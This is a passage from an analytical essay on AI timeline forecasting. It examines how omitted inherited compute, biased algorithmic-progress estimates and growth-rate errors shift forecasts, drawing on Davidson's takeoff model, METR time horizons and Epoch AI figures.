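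The chess experiments described earlier suggest that the base model matters. For one model size, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% of total compute as the budget grew, so at least 68% went to earlier training. If the same shares applied to a future language model, a forecast that counted only RL compute would be 0.8 to 2.1 years too early. There is no particular reason to expect those exact shares in a model thousands of times larger, but it would be surprising if developers could scale up the later stages indefinitely on today's base models.

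### A requirement that includes more than a fresh run needs

Counting compute from a model's whole lineage of training runs can also overstate how much compute is needed to build a similar system. OpenAI Five's lineage took about five times as much compute as the model trained from scratch that beat it. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a forecaster who used the lineage figure as the requirement for a similar system would predict its arrival 1.1 years too late.

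Forecasters can easily overcorrect for this omission by counting the same saving twice. The lessons that reduced the compute needed for the fresh run are themselves algorithmic progress, which the supply side already includes as a multiplier. If a forecaster lowers the requirement fivefold to match the final methods, only improvements made after those methods should count towards supply. Counting the earlier improvements as well could make the forecast as much as 1.1 years too early.

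### Missing compute that looks like better algorithms

The errors described so far change the estimated size of the compute supply or the compute requirement. Omitting inherited compute can also change the estimated growth rate, if the omitted share rises over time and a forecaster attributes the difference to better algorithms.

Suppose effective compute actually grows tenfold a year, and recorded compute falls behind lineage compute by a factor of 10 over two years, or about 3.2 a year. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is then 3.2 times too high, and a forecaster who combines it with the true growth in compute gets 32-fold growth a year. The forecaster would expect a gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude to close in 3 years instead of 4.5.

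As with single figures for effective compute, the error from omitting inherited compute cancels if the model estimates growth in compute from the same incomplete records, but not if it uses a more complete source, such as chip purchases.

The missing share has probably risen. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training, which can take significant compute.

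A tenfold omission in two years is probably too extreme for well-documented models. If pretraining's share of compute fell from 95% to 50% over three years, and a database recorded only pretraining, true growth of 10x would look like 12.4x. The same gap would appear to close about five months too early.

This residual can include more than inherited compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, and that forecasters should model it as a separate term. The distinction matters for extrapolation because data and algorithms may not keep improving at the same rate.

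The estimate of a threefold yearly gain between 2012 and 2023 may also be biased. Whitfill (2025) examines the model behind it in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The model assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. In reality, developers choose how much to scale up after seeing how good their algorithms are, so a statistical model can attribute the effect of algorithms to scale, or the reverse.

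The direction of this bias is unclear. The paper understates progress if companies with the largest datasets also have the best algorithms, but overstates it if a company with better algorithms needs less data to stay ahead. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

He has one hint about which applies. Controlled experiments found that more data reduces loss with an exponent of about 0.37, while the paper estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means the paper overstated the exponential rate of progress about ninefold, though he stresses that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Dividing the rate by nine would turn a threefold annual gain into a gain of about 13% a year. With training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, closing a gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude would then take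 6.7 years instead of 4.1. That shift is larger than any caused by the level errors above at the same growth in compute.

### Why growth errors get worse with distance

A level error causes the same delay whether the requirement is near or far. An error in the growth rate accumulates every year, so its effect is larger when the requirement is further away. In the table below, supply actually grows tenfold a year, and times are in years.

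| Gap in orders of magnitude | True time | Supply understated 11-fold | Growth overstated as 32x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

The level error always shifts the forecast by about one year. The growth error always makes the forecast shorter than the true time by a third, so it becomes the larger error once the gap exceeds about three orders of magnitude.

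If new compute is always one eleventh of lineage compute, both grow at the same rate, so omitting inherited compute doesn't change the growth trend. The factor of 11 affects the forecast date only when the forecaster compares the trend with a threshold from another source, such as an estimate based on the human brain. A threshold taken from the same records is too low by the same factor, so the date doesn't change.

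*Takeoff speeds update*, an online post, reran Davidson's model with newer inputs, and tested changes to the growth rate of effective compute and to the level required both separately and together. The original model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Raising the growth rate from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year moved the date to late 2034. Lowering the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP, with the original growth rate, moved it to 2032. Making both changes moved it to late 2028.

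An error in a level can matter as much as an error in a growth rate if it is large enough, and this one was a factor of 5,000. Astral Codex Ten reports a date of 2030 from Davidson's model and credits it to better growth figures, but in *Takeoff speeds update* those figures alone account for only about half of the shift. The same change in the requirement brought the date forward by about eight years with slow growth and six with fast growth. The simple formula would give 9.3 and 3.4 years. It gets the direction right but not the size, because growth in Davidson's model speeds up as AI takes over research and slows when developers reach spending limits.

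The post sets the new requirement by assuming that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, putting their training at roughly 1e27 effective FLOP, and adding Davidson's estimate of the remaining gap. If the 1e27 left out part of an inherited base, the requirement and the starting supply would be too low by the same factor, and the errors would cancel. The omission would not cancel under the original requirement of 1e36, which did not depend on the compute behind current models.

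### Reuse as a minor correction

Barnett's conclusion that reuse adds little is hard to dispute when each training run in a series uses more compute than the last. At today's growth in training compute of fivefold a year, leaving out every earlier run in the series makes a forecast about seven weeks too late.

Other inputs are far more uncertain than inherited compute. Epoch AI's 80% interval for software progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. If compute also grows fivefold a year, a gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude closes in 4.5 years at the low end of that interval and 1.9 years at the high end. Forecasters would therefore gain more from refining the software estimate than from tracing the compute inherited from old checkpoints.

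The correction reaches a full year only if the compute used per run grows twofold a year or less. At twofold growth, all the earlier runs together use as much compute as the latest one, so counting them doubles the total, which is equivalent to one year of growth. Twofold growth is well below the current rate, but it is at least as fast as the growth that better chips alone would provide if spending stopped rising.

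The argument doesn't cover a small RL stage on a large base. In that case, the inherited share can be worth more than a year even when compute grows quickly, as long as the base stays large relative to the new stage.

### Reuse as a way to save time

Barnett counts only FLOP, but reusing a checkpoint also saves calendar time. If better algorithms appear every few weeks, a developer who must start a three-month run to use them falls behind one who can add them to an existing model. On this view, forecasts that assume retraining from scratch are too late, even if reuse saves little compute.

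Davidson's note for Forethought is the best support for this, but the threefold slowdown in his main spreadsheets doesn't measure the benefit of reusing a checkpoint, because the developer keeps the old checkpoint in both versions. His theoretical analysis does cover retraining from scratch, and the slowdown there is only about 20%.

The effect is probably smaller still before AI automates research. Forethought estimates that a leading training run takes about three months and that frontier models are released one to two years apart. If developers did all their research before training, removing the training run would shorten this cycle by an eighth to a quarter. In practice, research and training overlap, so the cycle would shorten by less. Avoiding retraining matters most in scenarios where software improves extremely fast, where it could shift a forecast by months.

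### Extrapolating abilities instead of compute

A forecaster can avoid most of these accounting problems by measuring models' abilities instead of counting compute, then extending the trend to whatever level seems transformative. Tests measure finished models, so the results reflect everything a model inherited, whether or not anyone recorded it.

Ho and colleagues fitted their capability index to test scores alone, without using training compute or release dates. Leading models' scores on the index still rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The index explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and at its current rate of growth the horizon doubles every four to five months. Ho and colleagues extend the trend by three years and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028 (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

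The trend has remained linear since then. Epoch AI, which maintains a rescaled version of the index, reports steady growth of 14 points a year from September 2024 onwards. Extrapolating abilities also requires no separate estimate of algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, that estimate caused most of the error in Cotra's forecast.

An ability forecast still needs a threshold, and the conversion to years works the same way. If a forecast assumes that a transformative system needs a horizon of one month, but it actually needs ten, the forecast is 13 to 17 months too early at the current doubling time. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about compute requirements, which spans many orders of magnitude.

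Growth-rate errors are as harmful here as anywhere else. Ho and colleagues tested their own trend for a change in slope and found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Three years of progress at their average rate would take 4.7 years at the earlier pace and 2.4 at the later one. They treat this break with caution because the same method wrongly found a change 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. But a straight-line extrapolation assumes that the slope stays constant, and Ho and colleagues say that a slowdown in compute could make theirs wrong.

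### What happens if compute slows down

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker worked out what such a slowdown would do to METR's trend. In their model, time horizons grow in proportion to compute on a logarithmic scale, so

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. They find that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, whereas the simple trend gives 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the higher standard takes longer to reach and more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

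Growth in the leading labs' compute could plausibly slow within a few years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute could grow faster than the total because they were using only 15% to 20% of it. If their compute kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips, unless AI spending, already approaching $1 trillion a year, more than doubled every year.

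Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to six months if compute growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold, the current growth rate of chip sales. Small changes in growth can add up to years of delay. For example, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2030 on the existing trend, but around 2035 if construction took longer. Spending has not followed that slower path so far.

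The proportional rule may be too pessimistic. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they assume compute for experiments limits the discovery of better algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Capabilities also kept improving during a year when, according to Epoch AI, training compute hardly grew. This doesn't refute the rule, which concerns total research compute, because OpenAI's total was still growing fast. But even if strict proportionality is wrong, extrapolating from abilities alone gives forecasts that are too early when compute growth slows, as long as compute contributes substantially to the trend.

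Inherited compute becomes more important when a developer's budget stops growing, because the developer still has its old checkpoints and a forecaster has to decide what they are worth. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, an online analysis, uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model to examine a sudden tenfold cut in a company's research compute.

If the forecaster divides the company's accumulated training compute by ten, the company's best model immediately appears much less capable. This amounts to assuming the company must retrain from scratch on the smaller budget, and it makes the forecast too late. If the forecaster keeps the accumulated compute but multiplies all of it by the latest software efficiency, every new algorithm appears to improve training that finished years ago. The cut then seems to slow progress by about half or less, which makes the forecast too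 early.

The analysis instead weights each FLOP by the software efficiency of its own date, as in the stage-by-stage rule described earlier. Right after the cut, progress is ten times slower. It then speeds up somewhat, because better software makes each new FLOP contribute more. Getting from one capability milestone to the next takes about six times as long as it would if compute had stopped growing instead of being cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

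This analysis may still overstate the value of the checkpoints, because it assumes that one continuous training run never has to restart. If a new ability required a different architecture, the company would have to rebuild its base at a tenth of the former rate, and the delay would be longer.
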